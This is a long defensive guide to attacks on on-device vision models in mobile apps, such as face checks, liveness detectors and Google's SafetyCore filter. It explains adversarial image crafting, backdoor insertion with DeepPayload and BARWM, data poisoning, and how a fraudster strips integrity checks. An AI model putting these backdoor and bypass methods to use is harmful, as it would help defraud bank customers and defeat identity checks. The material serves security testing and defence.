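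Even when the model is completely isolated, the app still receives its answers. An attacker who can call the model many times can train a substitute on its inputs and outputs. Nayan and colleagues argue that such an attack might be detected, because about 10,000 queries would noticeably increase the phone's power consumption. This could expose an attack on a victim's phone, but it would not deter an attacker who uses their own phone.

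Without a standard way to run their own models in a TEE, developers have to adapt research systems, which is laborious. Nayan and colleagues tried ShadowNet, which splits a model between a TEE and a graphics processor. They reproduced its published results with the original test models in an emulated TEE, but couldn't test the models they had collected from real apps. Setting up ShadowNet involved converting the model, splitting it by hand according to a set of rules, and writing two programs. The prototype had been tested on only one development board. A small company would have trouble maintaining such a system across hundreds of different phones.

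### Marking the model to prove theft

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's behaviour that lets its owner recognise a copy. The owner adjusts some of the weights so that certain unusual inputs produce answers chosen in advance. If a competitor's app gives the same answers to those inputs, the owner has evidence that the competitor copied the model. The owner can run this test without seeing the competitor's model file.

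THEMIS adds watermarks to models already in the compact, read-only format used on phones. It rebuilds the model in an editable form, then calculates the new weights without retraining. Huang and colleagues report that it worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, with a watermark success rate above 80% in the situations tested. When THEMIS has no labelled data, accuracy on normal inputs can fall by up to 12.76%, which is hardly acceptable for a face check, though it might be for a photo filter.

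A thief can also damage the evidence of copying by converting the model to another format or changing how their app presents the answers. Watermarking a security model needs particular care, because an attacker who learned of an input that always produces a chosen answer could use it to get past the check.

Watermarking can help prove theft afterwards, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model or practising attacks on it. If a fraudster keeps the copy on a laptop, the owner has no app to test for the watermark.

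### Choosing what to protect

The right amount of protection depends on what a copy would be worth and to whom.

| Kind of model | What a copy gives away | Reasonable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, unchanged | Nothing new | None against copying |
| Public model retrained on company data | The value added by the data | Encryption; any disguise has to withstand comparison with the public original |
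| Costly model sold to many apps | Licence income, and practice against every customer | Encryption, obfuscation and a watermark |
| Model that approves logins, accounts or payments | A practice target for fraudsters | Encryption to slow copying, plus a check that works even if the model is public |

If an app uses a public face-recognition model, encrypting the file conceals very little, because an attacker who identifies the model can download it elsewhere. The developer would do better to work on the match threshold, the limit on tries and the server's checks.

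A developer who buys a liveness model should ask the supplier how many other apps contain the same version, and how quickly it could provide a different one after a leak. Once the unencrypted model has leaked, changing the encryption key won't help, and a new model might help only if it rejects the fakes that the old one accepted.

Developers shouldn't rely on secrecy at all when someone could use a copied model to take another person's money or identity. To check whether an app is secure without it, they can give the security tester the model file, the threshold and the image-preparation code at the start. If the tester can then get into other people's accounts, hiding the file would only have delayed the problem. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* likewise advises developers to test on-device models with methods that assume full access to the model.

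Researchers have focused more on hiding models than on preventing adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool the model. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, about half the defences are meant to prevent theft of the model and none addresses adversarial attacks, although these account for about a third of the attack papers. The review covers only work on phones and similar devices, so it leaves out general research on making models harder to fool.

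Limits on the harm a model's wrong answer can cause still help after the model leaks. At the invented bank, thieves took $14,400 a month under the better payment rules and $48,000 under the worse ones. If practicing on a copied model doubled the thieves' success rate, the monthly losses would rise to $28,800 and $96,000. The bank would still lose less under the better rules after a leak than under the worse rules with the model secret.

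## Testing the model against crafted images

An attacker who has copied a model can use it to craft adversarial examples, which are images altered to make the model misread them. The changes can be too slight for a person to notice.

### How a small change flips an answer

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let f(x) be the category that a classifier gives it. The image x + d is an adversarial example if

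f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here d is the list of changes to the pixels, ‖d‖ is their size, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows. A common measure of size is the biggest change to any single pixel value. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer counts as success, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer.

Suppose a toy liveness detector looks at only two features of an image, skin texture (a) and glare (b), each on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes

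score = 2a − 3b + 0.5

and accepts the face as live if the score is above 0. A printed photo with a = 0.5 and b = 0.6 scores −0.3, so the detector rejects it. Now let an attacker change each feature by at most 0.1. If he doesn't know the formula, he might raise both, which lowers the score to −0.4. If he knows it, he raises the texture to 0.6 and cuts the glare to 0.5. The photo then scores 1.2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.2 and passes.

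Real images have far more numbers to change, so each change can be much smaller. A face image of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 37,632 numbers. If a linear detector gives each number a weight of plus or minus 0.01, changing every number by one of the usual 255 brightness steps in the direction that helps the attacker would move the score by about 1.5. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by less than 0.01, because they would mostly cancel out. Ordinary camera noise is therefore much less likely to fool a model than crafted noise of the same strength.

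A neural network behaves roughly like a linear formula over a small range. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how a small increase in each pixel value would affect the model's error. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel one step in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and keeps the total change within the limit ε.

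In face verification, the fraudster has to pass as a particular person. Let g(x) be the face embedding of his image, e the owner's stored embedding and t the threshold. He needs a change d, no larger than ε, such that

similarity(g(x), e) < t ≤ similarity(g(x + d), e)

In the earlier example with three-number embeddings, the owner's embedding was (2, 1, 2), and a stranger's embedding of (−1, 2, 2) had a similarity of 0.44 to it. If a change to the stranger's image turned the −1 into 1, the similarity would rise to 0.89, above a threshold of 0.80. A lookalike's image needs a smaller change because its similarity starts closer to the threshold.

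Liveness detection may be easier to fool than the face match. It classifies a face as either live or fake, so any fake it misclassifies passes as live. An attacker who starts with a photo of the owner already has a matching face and only has to change the liveness result without spoiling the match.

### Attacks prepared on public models

To calculate a gradient, an attacker needs a model they can run and adjust freely. Developers often provide one unintentionally by taking a public model trained on more than a million ordinary photos, keeping most of its layers, and training only the last few on their own images. An attacker who recognises the public model can use it to craft images. The crafted noise distorts the output of the shared layers, which the app's own last layers then take as input.

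Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, found 267 models in LiteRT's format in 62,822 Android apps. Of these, 182 were identical models from a Google toolkit. Among the other 85, 43 had a structure more than 80% similar to a model in TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection. (That is 51%, though the paper's summary gives 61%.)

The researchers attacked ten of the adapted models with 11 methods, using ten images per model. The attacks succeeded 23% of the time on average when the images were crafted on the matching public model, compared with 7% when they were crafted on a public model picked at random. The closer an app's model was to its public original, the easier it was to fool. The average success rate was 4% against a model that detects spoiled fruit, which was 30% similar to its original, and 57% against a skin-cancer model that was 98% similar.

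The skin-cancer result probably overstates the danger. Images crafted on the wrong public model also appeared to fool the skin-cancer model, and the success rate was exactly 30% for ten of the 11 methods. The model may have misread three of the ten pictures before anyone altered them.

In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) built a better stand-in for the app's model and used it to craft images. They started from the same public model as the app's developer and trained it on images that the app's model had labelled correctly, so that it separated just two categories, such as stop signs and one other sign. In a laboratory test with 50 pictures of stop signs, the attack succeeded 34% of the time with the public model alone and 72% with the stand-in. The rate rose to 78% when the other category was the sign that the target model most often confused with a stop sign. For one kind of flower,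 the rates were only 14%, 36% and 44%.

The pair then attacked 53 Google Play apps whose developers had adapted public models, and fooled 38 of them. The apps in the study included tools for recognising skin cancer and traffic signs. Some attacks failed because the app had no file listing its categories, and others because the researchers couldn't find enough pictures for a rare task such as recognising prostate cancer, but neither obstacle made the model itself harder to fool.

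Retraining more of the public model may not protect an app from the stand-in attack. The 2021 study recommends changing the model's structure and weights as much as possible, but Huang and Chen's tests give little support for this. When they retrained only the last layer of a flower model, the attack succeeded 36% of the time. When they retrained another 10 to 60 layers, it succeeded 50% to 58% of the time. The test covered only one category, with 50 pictures.

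### When the attacker can't see the weights

Some apps keep their models in formats that outsiders can't open. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, tested 245 different models from Android apps, including 23 for face recognition and 14 for reading identity cards. Standard attack software worked directly on only 16. Once the researchers had determined how each app prepared its images and what the outputs meant, the attacks worked on 116 in total.

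The researchers could attack 41 of the models only by sending images to the app and reading its answers, which is called a black-box attack. In one approach, they collected pictures that fitted the app's categories, trained a substitute model on the app's answers, used the substitute to craft images and tried those images on the original. Against a dash-cam app that detects traffic lights, this took 50,000 queries, and eight of ten crafted images had the intended effect.

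The substitute method worked on seven of the 41 models. Two other methods, which adjust an image according to the app's output, brought the total to 13 (32%). The researchers defeated 103 (50%) of the 204 models they could examine directly. Hiding a model seems to help, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

On iPhones, Apple's Core ML format doesn't reveal a model's weights. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, got around this by looking for the same model in the Android version of the app. They rebuilt the Android copy in a form that can calculate gradients, used it to craft images, and tried them on the iPhone model. For ten models, the average success rate was 70% on the iPhone (75% in the paper's introduction) and 72% on Android. Protecting a shared model on only one platform therefore gains a company very little. The method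 works only if the two versions share a model, which was true of 332 of the 1,883 iPhone models in the study.

Rebuilding a model by hand takes work, because the versions in apps can normally compute answers but not gradients. In 2022, Deng and colleagues still thought it impossible to turn a LiteRT model back into its original. REOM, a tool that Zhou and colleagues presented in *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models*, automates much of the work by converting the app's model, through a common exchange format, into one that can compute gradients again. According to the 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues, a newer tool called TIM also reconstructs the code that prepares the images.

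### Comparing the success rates

The headline figures from these studies look alike but measure different things.

| Study | Tested | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 10 Android models | A wrong answer, and two researchers couldn't see the change | 23% of attempts |
| Huang and Chen | 53 Android apps | Images that fooled the app without people noticing | 38 apps (72%) |
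| Deng and colleagues | 245 Android models | One method worked on at least 80% of the sample images | 116 models (47%) |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 iPhone models | A wrong answer, and three doctoral students couldn't easily see the change | 70% of attempts |

The 47% figure is based on a strict standard for a successful attack. A model that misread 79% of the crafted images would count as having resisted the attack, even though a fraudster needs only one image that works.

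In another respect, the figures overstate the risk to face verification. The attacks were mainly untargeted, so an attack succeeded if the model mistook a magpie for any other bird. Deng and colleagues say that targeted attacks generally succeed less often. The results in the table don't measure how often a fraudster could pass as a chosen customer. They are more relevant to liveness detectors and image filters, which often have only two answers that matter.

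### The attack on Google's SafetyCore

Google introduced SafetyCore, Android's sensitive-image filter, in November 2024. Only Google Messages used the filter when Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine examined it in *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025).

The researchers worked on a Pixel 6 with Android 15. They found the model unencrypted among the files the service had downloaded, so they could copy it without observing the app as it ran. The model takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns four scores. Some scores rose above 0.5 for explicit pictures, but none did for harmless ones.

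They used REOM to rebuild the model in a form that can calculate gradients. Google had compressed the weights to 8-bit integers, which loses some precision. But the file also contains a scale s and a zero point z, from which anyone can recover a close approximation of a weight w from its stored integer q:

w ≈ s × (q − z)

For example, if s is 0.02 and z is 10, a stored value of 35 stands for a weight of about 0.50. The original weight might have been 0.507, but despite such errors the researchers saw no significant difference between the rebuilt model and the compressed one. Deng and colleagues had found that compression reduced the success of attacks by as much as 5% to 10%. The SafetyCore attack shows that developers can't rely on compression to prevent attacks.

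Guyomard and colleagues then used projected gradient descent to alter three harmless pictures, without changing the model on the phone. When they sent the pictures to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three and warned of possible nudity. They write that the same method can get an explicit picture past the filter, but they didn't show an example for ethical reasons. They also tried and failed to reconstruct typical training images from the model.

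An attack on the filter is plausible because the sender chooses the picture, but the researchers' claim that the sender could bypass the filter completely with any image goes too far. They demonstrated three false alarms and gave no success rate for causing either false alarms or misses. They also resized the pictures beforehand to fit the model and saved them in a format that kept the crafted noise intact. Resizing or JPEG compression on the way to the victim could remove some of that noise.

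All three researchers work for Skyld AI, a French company that sells protection for AI models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that unprotected models are dangerous. Their paper doesn't include a response from Google. They point out that crafted images may stop working when the model changes, so Google could update it to force attackers to start again. An attacker who can copy the new version could then repeat the process.

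### From an image file to a real face

The filter in Google Messages receives a file, and the crafted pixels can reach the model almost unchanged. A face check normally gets its picture from a camera. A printer can't reproduce tiny colour differences exactly, and the lens, the lighting and the angle all alter the result. The app then crops and shrinks the picture. A change of one brightness step per pixel is unlikely to survive this. (A fraudster who feeds a file into the software in place of the camera's picture avoids most of these losses.)

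A fraudster at home can use a much stronger pattern, because usually nobody is watching. Most of the studies allowed only changes that people wouldn't notice, which makes sense for a picture message or a road sign, but a test with that limit could underestimate the risk to an unattended selfie check. However, a visible pattern has to keep working as the head moves, and it may be more likely to trigger the liveness detector. It might also fail against Face ID, whose infrared images and depth map don't record the colours of a printed pattern.

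Deng and colleagues came closest to attacking a face check when they used a patch of 20 by 20 pixels to hide a face from an app's face detector. They pasted the patch onto the face in a picture and adjusted it over 5,000 rounds, until the detector missed the face in five patched pictures. They suggest that someone could wear such a patch, but they added this one digitally. Hiding a face would also normally stop a login, since the app would have no face to compare with the owner's.

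A phone's biometric class doesn't settle the question either, because Android's spoofing tests say little about a different person who wears a crafted pattern.

### What to test, and what the defences cost

Unlike an attacker, a developer has the original, trainable model. Testers can use it to craft images and then run them through the finished app, with its compressed model, cropping code and threshold. They should also craft some with the public model the developer started from, because an attacker can do this without opening the app.

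Testers should try to cause the specific error that would lead to a loss. For a face match, they should try to make other people pass as the owner. For liveness detection, they should try to make photos and recordings pass as live, and for an image filter, they should try to get explicit pictures through. They should try several values of ε, including ones large enough to make the changes visible if no person will look at the image. If an image fools the model as a file, they should print it or show it on a screen and try it in front of the camera, at different distances and in different light. They should repeat these tests on each new version of the model.

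If the model fails, the developer can try to make it more robust. Adversarial training adds crafted images, with the correct answers, to the training data. Another option is to alter every incoming image slightly, for example with JPEG compression, to damage any crafted noise. A third is to add a detector that looks for crafted images. Deng and colleagues tried all three on 20 models from real apps:

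| Defence | Effect on crafted images | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 37.5% stopped working | 2.8 hours of training |
| Altering the input | 17.0% stopped working | 0.03 seconds per image |
| Detecting crafted images | AUC of 82.1% for one detector, 71.5% for another | 1.2 hours of training, then 0.5 seconds per image |

The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random crafted image a higher suspicion score than a random normal one, so guessing would score 50%. If the scores for both kinds of image follow bell curves of equal width, the better detector would have to flag about one normal image in ten to catch half of the crafted ones. The invented bank, with a million face checks a month, would get nearly 100,000 false alarms a month.

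The other defences can also harm honest users. Retraining may make the model less accurate on normal images, and altering the input may blur details the model needs. The percentages in the table cover only crafted images, so each developer has to measure the effect on normal ones. After retraining a face model, the developer should reset the threshold so that the false acceptance rate is the same as before, and then compare the false rejection rates.

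Suppose adversarial training cuts the success rate of crafted images from 60% to 37.5%, but raises wrong refusals from 1% to 3%. The bank would turn away 20,000 more genuine customers a month. An attacker with three crafted images would still have about a 76% chance that at least one works, if their results were independent. The bank would probably do better to keep the more accurate model and require a signature from a key on the customer's own phone, which no change to an image can produce.

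## Keeping the model from being altered or replaced

An attacker who can alter an app's model may need only to hold a sign up to the camera, rather than craft an image that fools the model the developer shipped. Li and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can alter a model without its training data and without retraining it. Their tool, DeepPayload, adds a backdoor to a finished model file, and a chosen trigger activates it. They used the tool on the face-login, traffic-sign and banknote apps described earlier.

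### How DeepPayload works

DeepPayload hides a rule in a model file by building it out of arithmetic. In ordinary software, a programmer can hide a rule with an "if" statement, such as "if the message contains this word, skip the password", but a model file contains only arithmetic that runs on every input.

It leaves the original model f as it is and adds a small network g, the trigger detector, beside it. Both receive the image x. The detector estimates the probability that the trigger is in the picture, and a selector then computes the output y:

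y = m × target + (1 − m) × f(x)

The target is the attacker's answer, stored in the file as a constant. The switch m is 1 if g(x) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. It is also computed with arithmetic alone, by subtracting 0.5 from g(x), replacing a negative result with 0, and taking the sign, which is 1 for a positive number and 0 for zero.

Li and colleagues explain the method with a classifier for cats and dogs, but it works the same way for a liveness detector with two outputs, "live" and "fake". Suppose the attacker stores a target of 0.99 for "live" and 0.01 for "fake". With invented scores, the altered model behaves like this:

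| In front of the camera | f(x): live, fake | g(x) | m | Output: live, fake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.96, 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.96, 0.04 | accept |
| Printed photo | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.10, 0.90 | reject |
| Printed photo with the trigger | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.99, 0.01 | accept |

In the last row, the "live" score is 1 × 0.99 + 0 × 0.12 = 0.99. In the other rows, the output is identical to the original model's, so tests on ordinary pictures do not reveal the alteration.

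The attacker needs only five to ten photos of the trigger to train the detector. Li and colleagues pasted such photos into 13,394 public pictures at random sizes, angles and brightness levels. They also pasted in unrelated images and labelled those pictures trigger-free, so that the detector wouldn't react to just any pasted object. The detector has only 30,625 parameters and took about an hour to train. It keeps the strongest response from anywhere in the picture, so a small trigger in a corner can still activate it.

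Since the detector doesn't depend on the original model, an attacker can train it once and add it to many apps' models. The altered file accepts the same input and returns the same kind of output as before, so the app can load it without code changes.

### What the DeepPayload tests measured

Thirty volunteers photographed three triggers indoors, outdoors and in portraits, and took similar photos without a trigger. For the easiest trigger, the detector was 93.5% accurate across photos with and without it. In the paper's abstract, this figure appears as the success rate for triggering the backdoor. But the detector found only 89.3% of those triggers, so the attack would fail about once in nine attempts.

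| Trigger | Accuracy on all photos | Triggers detected | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 93.5% | 89.3% | 97.4% |
| Face mask | 81.0% | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| Handwritten letter | 78.5% | 58.1% | 98.0% |

The researchers also added the alert-icon backdoor to five standard image-recognition networks. It slowed each one by less than 2 milliseconds, measured on a server rather than a phone. Accuracy on 2,000 normal pictures fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points because the detector sometimes misclassified an ordinary object as the trigger. Few developers would notice such small changes in an app already in use.

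*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* reports that the attack did much more damage when it was repeated with a handwritten letter as the trigger. Accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points on two small networks and by about 35 points or more on two large ones, ResNet50 and VGG16. The paper suggests that large networks may be more sensitive to the added parts. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because the selector passes on the original answer unchanged whenever m is 0.

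False detections better explain the drop in accuracy. If the detector fires on a share p of normal pictures, accuracy falls from A to about A × (1 − p). ResNet50 fell from 68.1% to 31.4% and VGG16 from 64.3% to 29.2%, which both imply a p of about 54%. A detector that fires on about half of normal pictures probably has a set-up fault, such as pixel values on the wrong scale. A careful attacker can therefore achieve the original figure of 1.4 points, while a careless one might break the app so badly that its users complain.

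Of the 116 Android apps on which Li and colleagues ran the attack automatically, 54 still worked with the altered model. The other 62 attempts failed for these reasons:

| Reason for failure | Apps |
|---|---|
| The app detected or resisted repackaging | 34 |
| The tool couldn't read the model file | 18 |
| The model didn't take colour pictures as input | 8 |
| The model used an incompatible number format | 2 |

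Only the 34 apps in the first row had a defence that stopped the attack. The other 28 failures came from the prototype's limits, which a more persistent attacker might overcome.

The figure of 54 doesn't measure how many payments or logins the attack could defeat. The researchers demonstrated a false match in one simple face-login app, but they didn't report approving a payment or getting into a customer's account. The most popular app on the list was a payment app with over 100 million downloads, but the list doesn't include what its model did. Changing a model that reads card numbers would be much less serious than changing one that approves payments. Several other apps were developer demos.

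The researchers also submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, and none reported a problem. Most of these programs look for suspicious code, and DeepPayload doesn't change an app's code. Scanners may have improved since 2021, but developers shouldn't rely on them to find an altered model.

### Backdoors without an extra branch

In a model altered by DeepPayload, a second network is visible alongside the first when the model is opened in a viewer. Researchers have since found ways to make a backdoor less conspicuous. According to the 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues, MalModel hides its malicious content in the model's parameters.

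BARWM, the attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack*, leaves the model's structure unchanged. The attacker rebuilds the model in a trainable format, copies the weights across and collects pictures that fit the model's categories. The attacker then adds a trigger to some of the pictures, labels those with the desired answer, retrains the model on the whole set and converts it back to the phone's format. The trigger is a faint pattern that differs from picture to picture. A separate network generates it by hiding text in the image.

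The researchers tried BARWM and three other attacks on 11 models from real apps, including models for banknotes, traffic signs and diseases of the retina:

| Attack | Pictures with the trigger that got the attacker's answer | Accuracy on normal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.2% |
| DeepPayload | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Retraining with a white square as the trigger | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Retraining with random faint noise as the trigger | 95.6% | 91.0% |
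| BARWM | 96.4% | 91.2% |

Almost all of BARWM's advantage over DeepPayload seems to come from retraining, because a plain white square worked nearly as well as the faint pattern. The pattern mainly makes the trigger harder to notice. It's also less convenient for a fraudster in front of a camera, who would have to generate and show a suitable picture, while DeepPayload's trigger can be a letter on a piece of paper. The success rates are for image files, so they don't show how well the pattern would work when captured by a phone's camera.

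Retraining also requires more knowledge of the model. Of the 40 image classifiers in the researchers' collection of apps, only 11 had a purpose and set of categories clear enough for an attack.

TYPHON alters a model without retraining it. Huang and colleagues report that it makes a writable copy of the model, calculates new values for selected weights and writes them in. This can lower the model's accuracy or add a backdoor. The hard part is finding the right weights, because a model may have millions, and changing the wrong ones would also spoil its normal answers.

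A supplier's backdoor can stay dormant until the developer compresses the model, because compression rounds the weights. Suppose a trigger sets three inputs to 1, and their weights are 0.6, 0.6 and −1.2. The total is 0, so nothing happens. Rounding the weights to whole numbers gives 1, 1 and −1, and the new total of 1 could be enough to activate the backdoor. Compression to 8-bit integers rounds much more finely, so the attacker has to make small errors in many weights add up. Developers should therefore run their acceptance tests on the compressed file that goes into the app.

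### Changing the code around the model

An attacker can also change the code that prepares the picture, without altering the model. In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied 320 Android apps that use ML Kit, Google's set of ready-made models for tasks such as face detection. They inserted code that changes the picture's width, height or rotation before it reaches the model, and succeeded in 261 of the apps (82%).

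This figure is the number of apps into which the researchers could insert the code. They showed the effect on only two apps, where face detection and the separation of a person from the background stopped working when the picture was rotated incorrectly. Larger pictures also slowed face detection in a sample app. The attack therefore disrupts the model but doesn't make it accept a particular person. Disruption can still help a thief who knows the PIN if the app asks for it after a failed face check.

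Scrambling the names in the app's code didn't prevent the attack, because Sang and colleagues searched for fixed numbers and standard Android functions, which scrambling leaves unchanged. Checking the model file wouldn't detect the attack, because the attack doesn't change the file.

An attacker who can edit the code of an app with its own face check can lower the match threshold instead of altering the model. Cosine similarity never falls below −1, so changing the threshold from 0.80 to −2 makes every face match. On his own phone, this is simpler than a model backdoor and doesn't require him to understand the model. A backdoor is more useful to someone who can replace the model file but not the app, or who wants other people to use the altered model without noticing.

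### Poisoning the training data

An attacker may also plant a backdoor in the model before its release by adding misleading examples to the training data, a technique called data poisoning. The developer then unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested data poisoning on face recognition. The attacker knew nothing about the model or the rest of its training data and could only add pictures, as a dishonest member of the data-collection team might. About 50 poisoned pictures in a training set of some 600,000 were enough to make the model mistake more than 90% of pictures with the trigger for a person the attacker chose. Five were enough when the attack only had to work for pictures very similar to one particular image. In one demonstration, different people wearing the same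 pair of reading glasses could pass as the chosen person.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment using photos of ten volunteers with everyday objects such as sunglasses, stickers and a bandana. The attacker had to poison 15% to 25% of the training data. Because the training set had only about 430 clean photos, these percentages correspond to roughly 75 to 145 poisoned photos, so the result does not necessarily contradict the earlier study. The two studies used different models and triggers, but together they suggest that the number of poisoned photos may matter more than their share. If so, a very large training set offers little protection.

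The trigger's position also affected how often it worked. On one of the three networks that Wenger and colleagues tested, six of the seven objects worked at least 98% of the time, but earrings worked only 69% of the time because the model relied less on the edges of the face. Four established methods for detecting backdoors did not work as intended. They rely on pictures with a trigger causing unusual activity inside the model, but pictures with these real objects did not cause it.

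Both studies used models that choose from a fixed list of people in the training data. A phone's face check usually compares a new face embedding with one from an owner who enrolled long after training, so someone who poisons the training data can't choose that owner as the target. A liveness detector is probably an easier target, because it has the same "live" output for every customer. If a few dozen poisoned pictures trained it to accept any photo with a certain sticker, that sticker could work in every app that contained the model. Neither study tested this, but a company that buys a liveness model should ask who collected the training data and who could add to it.

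### Checks that run on the phone

The simplest defence is to compute a hash of the model file each time the app loads it and compare it with the value recorded at release. DeepPayload, BARWM and TYPHON all change the file, so they would change the hash. The app must run the same copy it checked, or an attacker could swap the file between the two steps.

If the app downloads its models, the developer can't build a fixed hash into the app for versions that don't exist yet. Instead, the developer signs each new model with a private key that never leaves the company, and the app contains the matching public key. The app loads a model only if

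Verify(public key, model file + version number, signature) = true

The version number stops an attacker from sending an old model that has a valid signature but a known weakness, as long as the app refuses versions older than its current one. The signature should also cover the threshold and the settings for preparing images, since changing those can do as much harm as changing the weights.

Signatures also help with models from outside the company. A developer who starts from a public model should download it from the original publisher and verify the publisher's signature or hash, if there is one. This shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but not that the publisher's training data was clean.

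MMGuard goes further and ties the model to its app. According to Huang and colleagues, it stores some of the weights in a disguised form and adds inputs that depend on a key, which the app derives partly from its own signature. As a simplified example, suppose the file stores each weight plus 7. The genuine app's signature produces the key 7, which the app subtracts to get the correct weights. If someone rebuilds the app and signs it themselves, the new signature might produce 4 instead, and every weight would be off by 3. MMGuard also checks the model's hash and stops the app from using a model that has changed.

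The tool worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps, and most of the failures involved models or operations it didn't support. It added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up, an increase of 50% to 69%. Customers might accept an extra half-second once per session, but not each time they unlock a phone.

An app can also check its own signature while it runs and shut down if the signature isn't the developer's. Anti-repackaging checks of this kind helped stop DeepPayload in 34 apps.

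### Why an attacker can remove these checks

All these checks protect a customer whose phone and app are still genuine. If another app overwrites a model in shared storage, or someone alters a download in transit, the genuine app detects the change and refuses to load the file.

A fraudster can edit the app on his own phone, including the check that the model is unaltered. However complicated the calculation, the check ends in a decision to continue or stop, and he can change the app so that it always continues. He can also replace the stored hash with the hash of his altered model, or replace the developer's public key with his own and sign the model himself. If the app gets its signature from Android, he can make the code return the original signature. The criminal group GoldFactory already fakes the app's signature in its altered banking apps.

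A second check that protects the first slows an attacker down, but he can edit that one too. MMGuard is harder to bypass because skipping the check doesn't restore the weights. But the attacker can still run the genuine app, watch it calculate the key and put the result into his altered copy. Huang and colleagues see this as a general limit of such schemes, because the code that enforces them is on a device the attacker controls.

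The 34 apps that resisted DeepPayload therefore resisted an automatic tool that moved on after a failure. The result doesn't show how long they would resist a person who studied one app for a week. Such checks are still useful, especially against criminals who alter apps in bulk, but a bank shouldn't treat them as proof that its model is unaltered.

### What a server can verify

A server can't verify which model an app is running by asking the app for the model's hash, because an altered app can keep a copy of the original file, send that file's hash, and run a different model. The server needs evidence that an altered app can't produce.

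Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest provide attestation, which is signed evidence about the app and, to some extent, the phone. The two services differ in detail, but the basic process for a payment is similar:

1. The server sends the app a random number that it has never used before.
2. The app combines this number with the details of the payment and passes the result to the attestation service.
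3. The service provides signed evidence tied to that result. Google's evidence covers whether the app matches a version that Google Play recognises and whether the phone passes certain integrity checks. Apple's links a key in the phone's secure hardware to a genuine copy of the app.
4. The server verifies the signature, the random number and the payment details, then decides whether to continue.

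The fraudster can't change the server's decision and doesn't have the keys that sign the evidence. If he repackages the app with a new model, threshold or image-preparation code, he has to sign it with a different key, and the evidence should no longer match the developer's app. This check covers the whole app package, including code that a hash of the model file doesn't cover.

However, attestation describes the app as installed, so it doesn't cover a model that the app downloads later, and it may miss changes made in memory while the app runs. It also tries to detect modified phones, which make such changes easier, but people have gotten modified phones past these checks before. Nor does attestation prevent a genuine app on a genuine phone from accepting a good mask as the user's face.

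The table compares a check inside the app with attestation for the main ways to alter a model.

| What the attacker does | Check inside the app | Attestation verified by a server | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the model file on a victim's phone from another app | Detects it | Misses it | Storage that other apps can't write to |
| Replaces a model during download | Detects it, if the developer signs models | Misses it | An encrypted connection |
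| Gets a victim to install a repackaged app | The attacker can remove it | Usually detects it | Transaction limits |
| Repackages the app on his own phone | The attacker can remove it | Usually detects it | A key on the customer's phone |
| Changes the model in memory on his own phone | The attacker can remove it | May detect the modified phone | A key on the customer's phone |
| Poisons the training data or supplies a bad model | Misses it | Misses it | Tests of the finished model; a second check that doesn't use it |

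If attestation fails, the signing key from the payment example still protects existing customers, but someone opening an account has no key yet. The server can at least repeat the face match with its own copy of the model, so altering the phone's copy doesn't help a fraudster in that step. It can also limit how many accounts it opens from one phone.

The bank also has to decide what to do when attestation fails, because some honest customers use phones without Google's services or with a modified version of Android. Suppose these customers account for 0.5% of the invented bank's million monthly face checks. Refusing them all would block 5,000 genuine payments a month. The bank could instead ask them for a PIN and set a lower payment limit, while still refusing to let an unverified app open an account or reset a PIN.

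## Securing the camera, the liveness check and the result sent to the server

If a bank repeats the face match on its own server, a fraudster can't alter the model there, but he can still choose the pictures it receives. A good model will recognise the customer in a photo of her, even if the fraudster sent it. If the server relies on a liveness result from the phone, he can change that result too. The camera, the liveness check and the messages between phone and server therefore need as much protection as the model.

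Zhang and colleagues tested how well real apps protected them. For their 2023 study they built XFVSChecker, which finds Android apps with server-side face matching and partly automates the tests of their design. (XFVS stands for "cross-side face verification system", because the phone does part of the work and the server does the rest.)

### Four steps from the camera to the server's answer

Suppose a customer has forgotten her payment password and the app asks for a face scan. Server-side face matching then takes four steps:

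1. **Initialization.** The app tells the server which account she claims and describes the phone, including any signs that someone has modified the operating system or the app. The server chooses the settings for the liveness check. If the phone looks risky, it can require a harder check or refuse.
2. **Face collection.** The app opens the camera and captures pictures or a short video.
3. **Liveness detection.** Models on the phone check that a live person is present. The app may add a checksum, a short number calculated from the data that should reveal any later change.
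4. **Identity verification.** The app uploads the pictures and the liveness result. The server looks for signs of tampering, runs its own liveness check, compares the face with the reference and sends back an answer.

The liveness check on the phone can only be a first filter, because whoever controls the phone can change the check's result. Developers use it anyway because checking every video on a server is expensive and requires customers to upload more pictures of themselves. Some of the software kits in the study had no liveness check on the server.

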